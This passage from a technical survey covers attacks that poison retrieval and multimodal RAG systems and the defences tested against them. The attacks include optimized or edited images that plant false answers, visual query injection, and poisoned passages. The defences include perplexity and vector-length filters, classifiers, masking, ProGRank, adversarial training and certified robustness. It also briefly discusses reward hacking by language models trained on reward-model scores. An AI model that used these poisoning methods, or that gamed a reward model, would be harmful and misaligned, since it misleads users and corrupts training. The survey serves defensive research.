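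The broad attack did not limit pixel changes to small ones, so it visibly damaged the page. A less damaging version shrinks the page and optimizes only a margin around it. With a 20% margin, it did almost as well as the broad attack on DSE (40.0%) but much worse on ColPali (9.9%). Success also varied widely across other document collections. On DSE, a single screenshot reached the top five for 69% of queries in one collection and 0.06% in another.

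Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, extended the attack to the answer. In their RAG system, a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, answers from the top-ranked page. They planted one page image and minimized

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_R\Big(\sum_{q\in Q^-}s(q,x)-\sum_{q\in Q^+}s(q,x)\Big)+\lambda_G\,\mathcal{L}_{answer}$$

The first part pulls the image $x$ towards the targeted queries $Q^+$ and away from all others, $Q^-$. The second part is low when the model gives the attacker's answer. In the targeted attack, this is usually a false answer to one question. In the universal attack, $Q^+$ contains every query and the attacker wants the model to refuse to answer, which makes the system useless.

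The table shows how often the planted image ranked first among about 1,000 pages when the attack could change the image by up to 8/255. The ranges cover three vision-language models.

| Retriever | One question (%) | Five related questions (%) | Any question (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP-L | 100 | 80–88 | 90–98 |
| ColPali | 40–60 | 12–20 | 0 |
| GME | 60–80 | 20–24 | 0 |

ColPali and GME, two newer models built for document search, resisted the universal attack. CLIP-L, which was not designed for this task, ranked a correct page first for only 21% of queries even without an attack, so its failure matters less to anyone choosing a retriever today. Each one-question rate comes from five runs, so 60% means three of the five. On a second collection, the one-question attack always ranked first on all three retrievers.

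Differences between the attacks may explain why ColPali's resistance seems to conflict with Zhuang and colleagues' 26.4%. Zhuang and colleagues allowed visible damage to the image, trained on about 30,000 queries instead of 80, ran 3,000 steps instead of 250, and didn't also need the image to control an answer. ColPali may therefore resist small changes but still be vulnerable to larger ones.

Shereen and colleagues suggest that the newer models resist because they have little modality gap, so no single region is close to all queries. They base this on two-dimensional maps of the embeddings, which are weak evidence. An experiment supports another cause. ColPali gives each query token and each image patch its own vector, and scores a page by

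$$s(q,x)=\sum_i\max_j\ e_{q_i}\cdot e_{x_j}$$

so every query token needs a good match somewhere on the page. Replacing the maximum with an average raised the universal attack's success from 0% to 25%.

Images optimized on one set of models never ranked first on entirely different ones. Pictures made by commercial image generators worked better. Gemini's ranked first for the targeted question in 60% to 100% of cases and GPT-5's in 20% to 40%, though GPT-5's were better at producing the false answer. Shereen and colleagues attribute the generated pictures' success to the text in them, which makes the attack a visual form of query injection.

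They call the defences they tried ineffective, but two of them look more useful than that:

- **Reading five pages instead of one.** They measured the similarity between the system's answer and the attacker's, where 1 is a verbatim match. On GME, the extra pages cut it from 0.56 to −0.11, and optimizing the image for five pages barely helped (−0.07). On CLIP-L, the same adaptation restored it from −0.05 to 0.57.
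- **A second model as judge.** Two of three judges passed at most 3% of the targeted answers on average. An attacker who optimized against a particular judge got 79% to 100% past it, but these images didn't fool the other judges. An operator who keeps the judge's identity secret would still benefit.
- **Rewording the query.** This had little effect, except that the one-question attack on ColPali fell from 60% to 20%.

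### Poisoned entries with a picture and text

Other RAG systems store pictures with text and accept questions about a photo. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) planted five picture-text pairs per question in a database of 481,782. Each text begins with the user's question and continues with a description supporting a false answer. The simpler attack pairs this text with an exact copy of the user's photo. The stealthier one generates a picture that fits the false description, then uses PGD to alter the picture, within a bound of 32/255, so that the pair is close to the query.

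The copied photo produced the false answer for 98% of 50 questions and the optimized picture for 90%, averaged over eight vision-language models. As with PoisonedRAG, the conditions favoured the attacker. The system read only three pairs, fewer than the attacker had planted. The attacker also knew the exact question and photo, but few real attackers could predict a photo that someone has just taken.

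The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the false answer under different defences.

| Defence | Copied photo (%) | Optimized picture (%) | Correct answers without an attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| Reword the question | 95 | 74 | – |
| Delete duplicate pictures | 54 | 94 | – |
| Retrieve by picture only | 85 | 60 | 35 |
| Retrieve by text only | 40 | 75 | 15 |
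| Retrieve by each and merge | 85 | 65 | 60 |

The last three rows come from a smaller test with 20 questions. These defences lose so many correct answers that few operators would accept them. Deleting duplicates takes little computation, but Liu and colleagues compared exact file fingerprints, so an attacker could evade this defence by changing one pixel in each copy.

They also tried purification, in which an image-generating model removes the perturbation from the picture. On a second dataset, this lowered the optimized picture's success rate by 66 percentage points but the copied photo's by only four, because a copy contains no perturbation to remove. Purification also cut accuracy without an attack from 82% to 70%, and processing 335,135 pictures took about 23 hours on four GPUs.

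Another defence, RoCLIP, replaces a picture's text with the text in the database that best matches the picture. *DSPrompt* (2026) describes how an attacker can get around this by optimizing the picture so that the false text is the best match.

### A false fact in the picture itself

Purification has nothing to remove from a picture that looks clean but shows something untrue. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with a genuine photo that answers a question and edit the relevant detail. For a question about how many toes a rooster has, the attacker would change the foot. One model plans the edit, an image editor makes it, and another model checks that the result supports the false answer. The attacker needs no access to the search system and adds no text.

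The edit changes little of the photo, so the photo's embedding stays close to the question's. Systems that search by automatic captions also tend to retrieve the edited photo, because a caption describes the rooster and rarely mentions its toes. The false detail has an effect only when the model uses the photo to answer the question.

Liang and colleagues tested 1,260 edited photos, adding each to a collection of up to 30,000 ordinary photos. In the largest collections, the edited photo ranked first for 57% to 88% of questions, depending on the retriever or captioning model. The whole attack succeeded 40% to 65% of the time across six recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a model had answered correctly without any picture, the edited photo changed its answer to the false one 62.4% of the time. Colour changes worked best, succeeding 86.9% of the time once the model had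 the photo, compared with 58.0% for changes to counts and 53.9% for changes to layout.

These rates exclude edits that failed the check, as about 27% of first attempts did. The attack also works only when a picture can show the answer. *FAIRP* (2026) gives the example that the attack can't target a question about who owns a building, and returns to optimized pixels for such cases.

The three defences had little effect. A forgery detector caught 3.9% of the edited photos, and checking their captions for injected instructions and false claims caught 22.8%. Giving the model three retrieved photos instead of one lowered the attack's success rate only from 70.6% to 63.1%. But the other two photos came from a general collection and probably didn't show the subject of the question, so this test is weak evidence of how a model would respond to a genuine photo that contradicts the edited one.

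## Detecting and filtering adversarial documents

A search operator can exclude suspicious documents from the index or rank them lower at search time. Both require a signal that separates adversarial documents from legitimate ones, and the signal has to be very accurate because legitimate documents are far more common.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a collection has ten million documents and an attacker has planted ten. A filter catches all ten and wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest documents. That is 10,000 honest documents, so only about one flagged document in a thousand is adversarial. In general, for a filter that catches a share $r$ of $A$ adversarial documents and wrongly flags a share $f$ of $N$ honest ones, the share of flagged documents that are adversarial is

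$$\frac{rA}{rA+fN}$$

Raising $r$ hardly helps here because $fN$ is so large. A reviewer spending one minute on each flagged document would need 167 hours to find the ten.

Filtering at search time makes the number of wrongful removals more manageable. If the operator checks only the 100 candidates retrieved for a query, the same filter wrongly removes about one legitimate document every ten searches. But the check has to run on every query, and a wrongly flagged page still loses its place in the results each time.

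### Perplexity

Optimized passages are often gibberish, which perplexity measures. For a text of $n$ words,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(d)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $P$ is the probability a language model gives each word after reading the words before it. If every word gets a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30. The check is cheap, since a small model such as GPT-2 can score each document once, when it enters the index.

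In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) measured the perplexity of irrelevant documents from Natural Questions before and after four attacks. Their own attack, AdvRAGgen, uses a language model to paraphrase the document so that the retriever returns it for a chosen query.

| Attack | Contriever | ANCE | Multilingual E5 | GTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 143 | 143 | 143 | 143 |
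| HotFlip, tokens in one place | 989 | 5,726 | 113 | 224 |
| HotFlip, tokens spread out | 1,827 | 12,021 | 392 | 447 |
| Pasted query | 119 | 119 | 119 | 119 |
| AdvRAGgen | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |

A perplexity filter catches most of the HotFlip documents. But documents with a pasted query have lower perplexity than untouched ones, so a filter strict enough to remove them would first remove most of the untouched ones. Paraphrasing every document before indexing also disrupted the HotFlip attacks, but not the pasted queries or AdvRAGgen.

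Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a lenient perplexity filter on E5, setting the threshold at the highest perplexity of any genuine passage so that no genuine passages were removed. The filter still caught the standard GASLITE passages. The more fluent variants kept most of their success, and even after filtering they did better than earlier attacks did without a filter.

A stricter filter does little better against fluent attacks. Qian used a threshold of 50, just above the 95th percentile for genuine Natural Questions passages. It caught 94.2% of Joint-GCG's passages but only 8.7% of SilentRetrieval's. That is about 300 of the 3,452 passages SilentRetrieval planted in the 361,000-passage collection, and the filter would also flag up to 18,000 genuine ones. Lowering the threshold further isn't practical, because genuine passages average 28.4 and a threshold of 30 would delete a large share of them.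 An attack built to stay under 30 still reached the top ten for 76.3% of questions. Learned detectors, including one that looks for unusual embeddings, caught 31.6% to 34.2% of SilentRetrieval's passages.

Both studies measured Natural Questions text with GPT-2, but their averages for untouched text were 143 and 28.4. The way a system cuts and cleans its documents evidently affects these values a lot, so an operator can't copy a threshold from a paper.

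### Vector length

Operators of dot-product retrievers can also remove passages with unusually long vectors. This costs almost nothing, because the system has already computed the vectors.

This restriction cut GASLITE's success on the fine-tuned Contriever to 9.6% of concept queries, even after Ben-Tov and Sharif adapted the attack to it. The filter removed the standard GASLITE passages, and simpler attacks almost never succeeded after filtering.

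Vector length is a better signal than perplexity on this model because the attack depends on long vectors. An attacker can avoid gibberish, which is a by-product of the token search, without losing much, but giving up long vectors removes most of the advantage that dot-product scoring offered. This evidence comes from one adapted attack on one retriever, and Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that attackers could improve on it. The filter also doesn't protect retrievers that use cosine similarity.

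### Keyword density and query overlap

A filter for keyword stuffing measures how much of a document consists of repeated words. Three copies of the reheating question are easy to spot in an average-length passage, but a single copy is not, because many legitimate pages open with the question they answer.

Comparing the document with the query gives a sharper test, but only at search time, when the query is known. Shared words are weak evidence of an attack, since relevant documents usually contain words from the query, as did many irrelevant ones in Alaofi and colleagues' tests. A word-for-word copy of a long query is more suspicious. A check for exact copies would catch the crudest attacks but miss fluent sentences from IDEM or CRAFT and passages written for a topic rather than a particular query.

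### Trained classifiers

A classifier can learn such patterns from examples. Tamber and Lin trained two ModernBERT classifiers on MS MARCO passages into which they had pasted queries, keywords or unrelated sentences. The two were trained identically, except that the unrelated sentences were random for one and hateful for the other.

Each cell below gives two percentages, the first for the classifier trained on random sentences and the second for the one trained on hateful sentences.

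| Collection | Honest passages flagged | Pasted queries missed | Random sentences missed | Hateful sentences missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MS MARCO, 2019 queries | 1.2 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 26.3 | 0.9 / 0.5 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 10.2 | 0.7 / 18.2 | 0.6 / 0.5 |
| FiQA | 3.2 / 12.6 | 0.6 / 3.0 | 0.8 / 12.9 | 0.9 / 0.4 |
| SciFact | 1.0 / 1.5 | 0.3 / 11.6 | 0.8 / 12.2 | 0.7 / 0.8 |
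| TREC-COVID | 1.4 / 1.2 | 0.2 / 1.0 | 8.9 / 23.7 | 12.7 / 5.3 |

The classifier trained on random sentences misses very few adversarial passages outside TREC-COVID, a collection of scientific articles. But adversarial passages are rare, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. The classifier flagged 1.2% of MS MARCO, or about 103,000 passages. Some of these do mix unrelated sentences, probably because the software that extracted them from web pages joined separate parts of a page. On FiQA, the classifier trained on hateful sentences flagged one in eight legitimate passages, apparently because the informal posts contain swear words.

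The classifier trained on hateful sentences also missed many more pasted queries on CLIMATE-FEVER and SciFact, although both classifiers had the same training on pasted queries. Small changes in the training data can therefore weaken detection of an attack the data still covers.

Attacks missing from the training data are a bigger problem. In 2023, Chen and colleagues, who also developed IDEM, trained classifiers to recognize documents edited by PRADA, PAT and IDEM. According to Tamber and Lin's summary, the classifiers worked only on the kinds of manipulation in their training data. An operator would therefore need examples of an attack before filtering it.

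### Making the retriever or judge less trusting

Instead of filtering, Tamber and Lin also fine-tuned BGE-base to give altered passages lower scores, a simple form of adversarial training. For a query $q$ and its relevant passage $p$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{q\cdot p/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot p_j/\tau}+\sum_j e^{q\cdot x_j/\tau'}+\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j/\tau'}}$$

The letters stand for embeddings of length 1. The sum over $p_j$ covers the relevant passages for all queries in the training batch, including $p$. The $x_j$ are relevant passages with an unrelated sentence inserted, and the $y_j$ are irrelevant passages with a query or keywords pasted in. Training lowers the loss by pushing these altered passages away from the query.

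Its strength is sensitive to the constant $\tau'$. An altered passage with a similarity of 0.8 counts about 1,400 times as much at $\tau'=0.01$ as at 0.011. The table compares these strong and mild settings for a model trained on random sentences. The attack figures are averages over different numbers and positions of query copies.

| Collection | Pasted query ranks first: original / mild / strong (%) | nDCG@10, original | nDCG@10, fine-tuned without attacks | nDCG@10, mild | nDCG@10, strong |
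| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MS MARCO, 2019 queries | 9.0 / 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.702 | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.709 |
| FiQA | 43.4 / 7.0 / 0.9 | 0.406 | 0.396 | 0.308 | 0.258 |
| SciFact | 62.7 / 20.3 / 4.7 | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.691 | 0.638 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 62.6 / 19.2 / 4.6 | 0.312 | 0.236 | 0.183 | 0.169 |

Gaining robustness did not reduce search quality on MS MARCO, but it reduced it substantially on unfamiliar collections, by more than a third on FiQA. Fine-tuning on ordinary MS MARCO data caused only a small part of the loss on FiQA, but about half of the loss on CLIMATE-FEVER. The strong setting also worked against inserted sentences, reducing the share of altered passages in the top five on SciFact from 94.8% to 15.1%.

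Tamber and Lin added two rules to the LLM judge's prompt. The judge had to give a 0 to passages with harmful, irrelevant content, and could not give a 3 to passages with unrelated content. On the 2019 queries, the share of passages with a hateful sentence that scored at least 2 fell from 76.9% to 16.9%. For passages with a random sentence, the share with a perfect score fell from 34.6% to 8.4%, but 85.4% still scored at least 2, which the new rules allow. The new prompt also made the judge's ordinary grades somewhat worse, raising its average disagreement with human assessors from 0.56 to 0.64 points on the four-grade scale.

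### Splitting and masking documents

A legitimate document's relevance is often spread through its text, while an attack may depend on a few added words. Pathmanathan and colleagues based two defences on this difference.

RAGPart works when the operator builds the index:

1. Split each document into $N$ fragments and embed each one separately.
2. Average the embeddings of every possible set of $k$ fragments. With $N=5$ and $k=3$, this gives ten vectors per document.
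3. Build a separate index from each set of vectors, search all of them, and return the documents that appear most often.

If the attacker's text occupies two of the five fragments, nine of the ten three-fragment combinations include at least one of them, but only three include both. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that averaging a single bad fragment with two clean ones neutralizes it, so the attacker controls only three of the ten votes and loses. When they instead joined the raw text of the fragments before embedding it, the defence failed against every attack they tried.

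That assumption is weakest for dot-product retrievers, where one fragment with a very long vector can dominate the average. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider such vectors hard to produce, but GASLITE produced unusually long ones on Contriever, so RAGPart would probably also need a filter on vector length. Averaging also cannot help if the attacker's text fills most of the document. The operator must also store ten vectors per document instead of one.

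During search, RAGMask hides a few tokens of each candidate at a time and remeasures its similarity to the query. If hiding the tokens lowers the similarity by at least a set amount $\delta$, RAGMask deletes them, then reranks the candidates by what remains. Suppose the rice-cooker shop's page scores 0.80 with a pasted question and 0.45 without it. With $\delta=0.2$, RAGMask deletes the question and the page's score falls to 0.45. An honest passage that answers the question in one short phrase could also lose that phrase and rank lower. Checking 20 candidates of 100 tokens each, five tokens at a time, takes 400 extra runs of the encoder per query.

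On Natural Questions and FiQA, RAGPart and RAGMask both reduced attack success more consistently than perplexity filtering or paraphrasing did. RAGPart blocked slightly more attacks, and RAGMask lost fewer relevant documents on clean queries. But the HotFlip attacks in these tests were weak. Each search ran for only 30 rounds, compared with 5,000 in Zhong and colleagues' work, and Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the attack often failed on the stronger retrievers even without a defence.

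They also acknowledge that neither method can stop a false document that is naturally on topic. A page that places Mount Everest in Spain matches a question about the mountain's location as well as a correct page does, and it contains no added words to delete.

### Perturbing the model

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, look for instability inside the retriever. For each query and candidate passage, ProGRank randomly hides some tokens and switches off parts of the encoder, and repeats this 20 times. Each time, it computes the gradient $g_r$ of the similarity score with respect to the weights of one small layer. It then measures how well the $R$ gradients agree:

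$$\mathrm{Rep}=\frac{\big\lVert\frac{1}{R}\sum_r g_r\big\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r\lVert g_r\rVert^2}}$$

Two identical gradients give 1. Two gradients of equal length at right angles give 0.71, and two that point in opposite directions give 0. If a passage owes its score to a few optimized tokens, hiding them changes the gradient sharply, so its value should be low. The new ranking score is

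$$\tilde s=s-w\,\big(P_{dr}-\log\mathrm{Rep}\big)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity, $P_{dr}$ is a second penalty for gradients that stray far from their average, and $w$ is larger for passages with high scores. $P_{dr}$ can approach 6 while a cosine can't exceed 1, so an unstable passage can fall a long way even if it is relevant.

Yin and colleagues compared ProGRank with three other defences against the PoisonedRAG, Joint-GCG and LIAR-RAG attacks. GRADA reranks documents using a graph, GMTP checks how probable a document's most influential tokens are, and RAGuard repeats its checks, leaving out one document at a time. Each cell gives results for HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. The clean scores use a different measure of answer quality for each dataset.

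| Defence | False answers under attack (%) | Correct answers under attack (%) | Score on clean questions (0–100) | Seconds per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.2 / 67.8 / 79.9 | 0.9 / 16.5 / 8.1 | 44.0 / 17.5 / 23.5 | – |
| GRADA | 5.5 / 2.8 / 8.8 | 28.6 / 56.7 / 42.6 | 25.1 / 15.0 / 25.1 | 0.9 |
| GMTP | 6.4 / 1.3 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 28.0 / 22.0 | 30.0 / 10.0 / 24.5 | 14.6 |
| RAGuard | 38.0 / 30.2 / 37.6 | 35.1 / 40.6 / 45.0 | 43.1 / 17.5 / 23.5 | 118.2 |
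| ProGRank | 1.1 / 0.0 / 0.4 | 39.0 / 38.2 / 44.7 | 30.4 / 22.5 / 20.2 | 4.7 |

The 0.4% for ProGRank on MS MARCO is the average of the three attacks' results. Yin and colleagues print 3.3%, which doesn't match them.

ProGRank nearly eliminated the false answers, but its clean score on HotpotQA fell by almost a third, and it takes nearly five seconds per query, which is too slow for most search engines. The apparent gain on clean Natural Questions is smaller than the variation between runs. The tests were also small, with 100 questions per dataset and only 50 clean passages for each. A real collection would contain far more clean passages, and some of them would be unstable too.

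Yin and colleagues also tested ProGRank against attacks optimized to evade it. False answers averaged below 5% on every dataset, a much better result than perplexity filtering had against adapted attacks. The researchers didn't test fluent passages like SilentRetrieval's, whose similarity to the query may depend less on a few fragile tokens. Independent tests would also help, because defences often do worse against attackers who know them. Yin and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of 13 poisoning attacks and seven defences, by B. Zhang and colleagues, as evidence that adaptive poisoning weakens many defences.

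## Training and certifying rankers to resist attack

A filter leaves the ranker as vulnerable as before. An operator can instead train the ranker to resist attacks, or design the system so that certain attacks provably can't succeed. A trained ranker mainly resists attacks similar to those it was trained on, whereas a proof, usually called a certificate, covers every attack within its stated limits, including new ones.

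### Penalizing altered documents

Adversarial training shows the model altered documents while it learns to rank. One form adds a penalty to the usual ranking loss whenever an altered document $\tilde d$ outscores its clean version $d$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{rank}+w\,\max\big(0,\;s(q,\tilde d)-s(q,d)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the relevance score and $w$ is the penalty's weight. If a change raises the rice-cooker shop's page from 0.60 to 0.75, the penalty is $0.0225\,w$. If the changed page scores 0.59, there is no penalty. When the query is pasted into an irrelevant passage, the penalty applies if that passage outscores the relevant one.

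Training against attacks often makes a ranker slightly worse on clean documents. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, explain this by splitting the ranker's error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{rob}=R_{nat}+R_{bdy}$$

The natural error $R_{nat}$ is the share of clean documents that the model ranks incorrectly. The boundary error $R_{bdy}$ is the share of documents that it ranks correctly but whose rank a permitted synonym edit could change. Ordinary training lowers only the natural error, so an accurate ranker can still be easy to attack.

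They prove that the boundary error is at most the share of documents whose rank changes under the worst permitted edit. Estimating that share takes no relevance labels, only the model's own rankings before and after an edit. Their method, PIAT, therefore minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{nat}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{nat}$ compares the model's ranking with labelled data, and $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ compares its ranking of a clean list with its ranking of the same list after PRADA has edited some of the documents.

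The table shows results for a BERT reranker. MRR@10 is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting 0 if none is in the top ten.

| Training | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, attacked | Attacked documents that rose (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.3831 | 0.3225 | 92.1 |
| With random synonym edits | 0.3705 | 0.3315 | 63.2 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.3743 | 0.3451 | 55.1 |
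| PIAT, best version against attack | 0.3892 | 0.3728 | 36.1 |

Plain adversarial training reduced accuracy somewhat and PIAT didn't, so making a ranker more robust doesn't have to make it less accurate. But more than a third of the attacked documents still rose in the rankings, and the test used the same kind of attack as the training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only word substitution.

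### One framework for search and reward models

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) extends the idea to dense retrievers, rerankers and reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use those scores to train the language model to answer better. All three kinds of model can fail by scoring a bad text above a good one, which is easy to test for.

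The researchers trained a BERT-based E5 retriever, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 reranker and a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model. They attacked all three with HotFlip swaps and sentence injection, and the retriever and reranker with query injection too. They also used two attacks that need no gradients. The first makes simple edits, which insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words. The second replaces words with others that fit the context, proposed by a language model that fills in blanks.

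The HotFlip, simple-edit and language-model swap attacks each run for up to 512 steps and try 256 versions per step. Against the search models, each attack starts from an irrelevant passage and succeeds if that passage ranks first. Against the reward model, it succeeds if the edited answer outscores the preferred one. Sentence injection succeeds if the insertion raises the text's score at all.

For training, Tamber and colleagues used single-step versions of the simple edits, HotFlip swaps and injections. They also tried applying projected gradient descent (PGD) to the tokens' input vectors instead of to pixels, and training the model to give paraphrases similar scores. Paraphrasing helped little, so they left it out of their combined method.

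The table covers medium-strength training. The first three attack columns give the success rate in percent and, in brackets, the average number of steps, counting each failed attack as 512 steps. For the search models, quality is nDCG@10 times 100, averaged over 12 collections; for the reward model, it is accuracy in predicting preferences.

| Model and training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Sentence injection (%) | Query injection (%) | Quality |
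| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retriever, ordinary | 99.7 (63) | 100 (16) | 100 (34) | 31.2 | 4.3 | 57.0 |
| Retriever, HotFlip | 99.7 (66) | 100 (18) | 100 (35) | 30.2 | 3.7 | 56.8 |
| Retriever, injection | 99.3 (64) | 100 (16) | 100 (34) | 10.2 | 1.7 | 57.0 |
| Retriever, combined | 93.5 (163) | 100 (24) | 100 (44) | 10.4 | 1.3 | 57.7 |
| Reranker, ordinary | 94.2 (122) | 97.9 (62) | 93.8 (88) | 21.1 | 3.1 | 61.5 |
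| Reranker, HotFlip | 85.2 (202) | 88.3 (178) | 91.4 (111) | 21.8 | 3.0 | 61.5 |
| Reranker, injection | 96.2 (112) | 100 (52) | 95.9 (83) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 61.9 |
| Reranker, combined | 80.8 (273) | 94.5 (151) | 92.4 (116) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 62.4 |
| Reward model, ordinary | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) | 2.3 | – | 63.3 |
| Reward model, HotFlip | 73.7 (226) | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76) | 2.0 | – | 63.2 |
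| Reward model, injection | 85.0 (163) | 92.0 (142) | 97.7 (74) | 0.0 | – | 63.4 |
| Reward model, combined | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) | 0.0 | – | 62.9 |

Protection transfers fairly well among the three search attacks but poorly between them and injection. Training on simple edits, for example, also slowed HotFlip attacks on all three models. HotFlip training, however, left the reranker about as vulnerable to inserted sentences as before, and injection training made it slightly more vulnerable to token swaps. The reward model was an exception, since injection training also slowed every search attack on it.

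Combined training gave the broadest protection, though a model trained against a single attack sometimes resisted that attack better. Combined training also raised average search quality by 0.7 points for the retriever and 0.9 for the reranker. Training with PGD alone raised it by 1.1 and 0.7 points, so PGD probably accounts for much of the gain. The reward model became slightly less accurate, but a version with 8 billion parameters improved from 66.9 to 67.8.

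These results look much better than those for BGE-base, which lost about a quarter of its search quality on FiQA after even mild adversarial training. The combined retriever's nDCG@10 on FiQA fell only from 0.407 to 0.397. This may be partly because the new penalty disappears once the altered text no longer outscores the clean text, whereas the BGE training kept pushing altered passages away from the query. The new models also trained on four datasets instead of just MS MARCO, which may explain as much of the difference.

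A passage satisfies the penalty completely if its score drops even slightly when the shop inserts an advertisement, so it could still rank second, directly below the clean original. Passages with inserted advertisements may therefore remain in the results despite the reranker's 0.3%, and Tamber and colleagues don't report how many stay in the top five.

### Small attack budgets and attackers who adapt

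The search attacks still nearly always succeed against the retriever. Combined training mostly makes the attacker work longer, and a test that stops too early can mistake this for immunity. Tamber and colleagues show this with a retriever strongly trained against simple edits:

| Search | Versions tried, at most | Success on ordinary retriever (%) | Success on trained retriever (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
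| 64 versions per step, 128 steps | 8,192 | 72.2 | 9.3 |
| 256 versions per step, 512 steps | 131,072 | 99.7 | 78.0 |

With the smaller search, the trained retriever looks nearly safe. With 16 times the budget, most attacks succeed.

The search attacks ran directly against each trained model, and HotFlip used that model's own gradients, so these tests measure an attacker who adapts. However, such an attacker can change so many words that the passage might become relevant, and the success criterion doesn't rule this out.

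The injection tests are weaker evidence because they didn't search for wording that works. They inserted random sentences at fixed places or used a language model to blend them in. If each attempt on the combined reranker succeeds 0.32% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 different sentences has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once. Against the combined retriever, where each attempt succeeds 10.4% of the time, at least one success would be almost certain.

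### Less reward hacking

A language model being trained on scores from a reward model also acts as an adaptive attacker, because it can learn to write answers that score well without being better. This is called reward hacking. Tamber and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using either an ordinary reward model or one that had undergone combined adversarial training. The language models tended to drift less from their starting point when the reward model was adversarially trained.

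Gemini 3 Flash then compared answers from the 8-billion-parameter versions. It preferred the model trained with the robust reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the other in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The difference is small but statistically significant. A strongly trained reward model gave the same benefit despite being barely more accurate on benchmarks than the ordinary one, which suggests that robustness itself helped. The evidence for less reward hacking is indirect, because the researchers didn't count answers that exploited the reward model.

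### Certified top-K robustness

If an attacker can keep each word of a 58-word passage or replace it with a single synonym, there are $2^{58}$ possible versions, or about 288 quadrillion, and even a very large search covers only a tiny share of them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, look for a proof that covers every version.

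They call a ranker certified top-$K$ robust for a query if

$$\mathrm{Rank}(q,d')>K\quad\text{for every } d \text{ ranked below } K \text{ and every } d'\in S_d$$

where $S_d$ contains every version of $d$ that an attacker can make by replacing words with synonyms from a fixed list. In other words, no synonym edit can bring a document from outside the top $K$ into it.

Their method, CertDR, uses randomized smoothing. It makes many copies of each document, replacing each word with a random choice from a set of close synonyms that includes the word itself. It then ranks documents by $\bar f(q,d)$, their average score over these copies, which lies between 0 and 1.

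Averaging limits what a synonym can achieve. If the shop changes "boiled" to "cooked", the two words have mostly the same synonyms, so the random copies of the old and new pages are mostly the same too. Let $a_w$ be the smallest overlap between the synonym set of word $w$ and that of any word the attacker could replace it with. Then

$$\bar f(q,d')\le\bar f(q,d)+\Delta_d,\qquad \Delta_d=1-\prod_{w\in d}a_w$$

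The product is the share of random copies that the two versions have in common in the worst case. Only the remaining copies can score differently, and each can gain at most 1. The ranker is therefore certified for the query if the document at rank $K$ leads the next one by more than the largest possible gain:

$$\bar f(q,d_K)-\bar f(q,d_{K+1})>\max_{d}\Delta_d$$

where the maximum runs over the documents below rank $K$. If a document has ten replaceable words with 98% overlap each, an attacker can gain at most 0.18. With 50 such words, the limit rises to 0.64, so a certificate would need a very large gap between two neighbouring results.

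That requirement makes certificates rare. Wu and colleagues could certify the top ten results of a BERT reranker for only 3.0% of queries over web documents and 9.5% over passages. For first place alone, the figures were 15.5% and 14.0%. Smoothing also lowered MRR@10 on the web documents from 0.443 to 0.364 with training on randomly altered text, and to 0.226 without it. The certificates are statistical, because the method estimates each average from 1,000 randomly altered copies and accepts a 5% chance of error.

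In the reported results, PRADA raised 40.0% of web documents with CertDR, compared with 96.7% without a defence. But the 40.0% covers only certified queries, which were six of the 200 (3.0%). These successful attacks don't contradict the certificate, since a document can rise without entering the top ten.

The proof holds only for edits in $S_d$. It relies on the overlap between the random copies of the old and new text, which can be calculated only when the text keeps the same length and every new word comes from the list. The guarantee doesn't cover an unlisted synonym, a pasted query, a single inserted word or a newly planted passage. The certificate also doesn't show that the protected results are relevant.

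*RobustMask* (2025) covers a wider range of edits by randomly masking words and having a language model fill them in. It certifies more than 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to characters, words or phrases that affect up to 30% of the content. This figure isn't directly comparable with CertDR's, which counts queries rather than candidates.

### Isolating passages in RAG

A certificate for RAG can remain valid whatever the poisoned passages contain, as long as there are no more than a set number of them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides such a certificate with RobustRAG, a defence that keeps each passage from affecting how the model reads the others.

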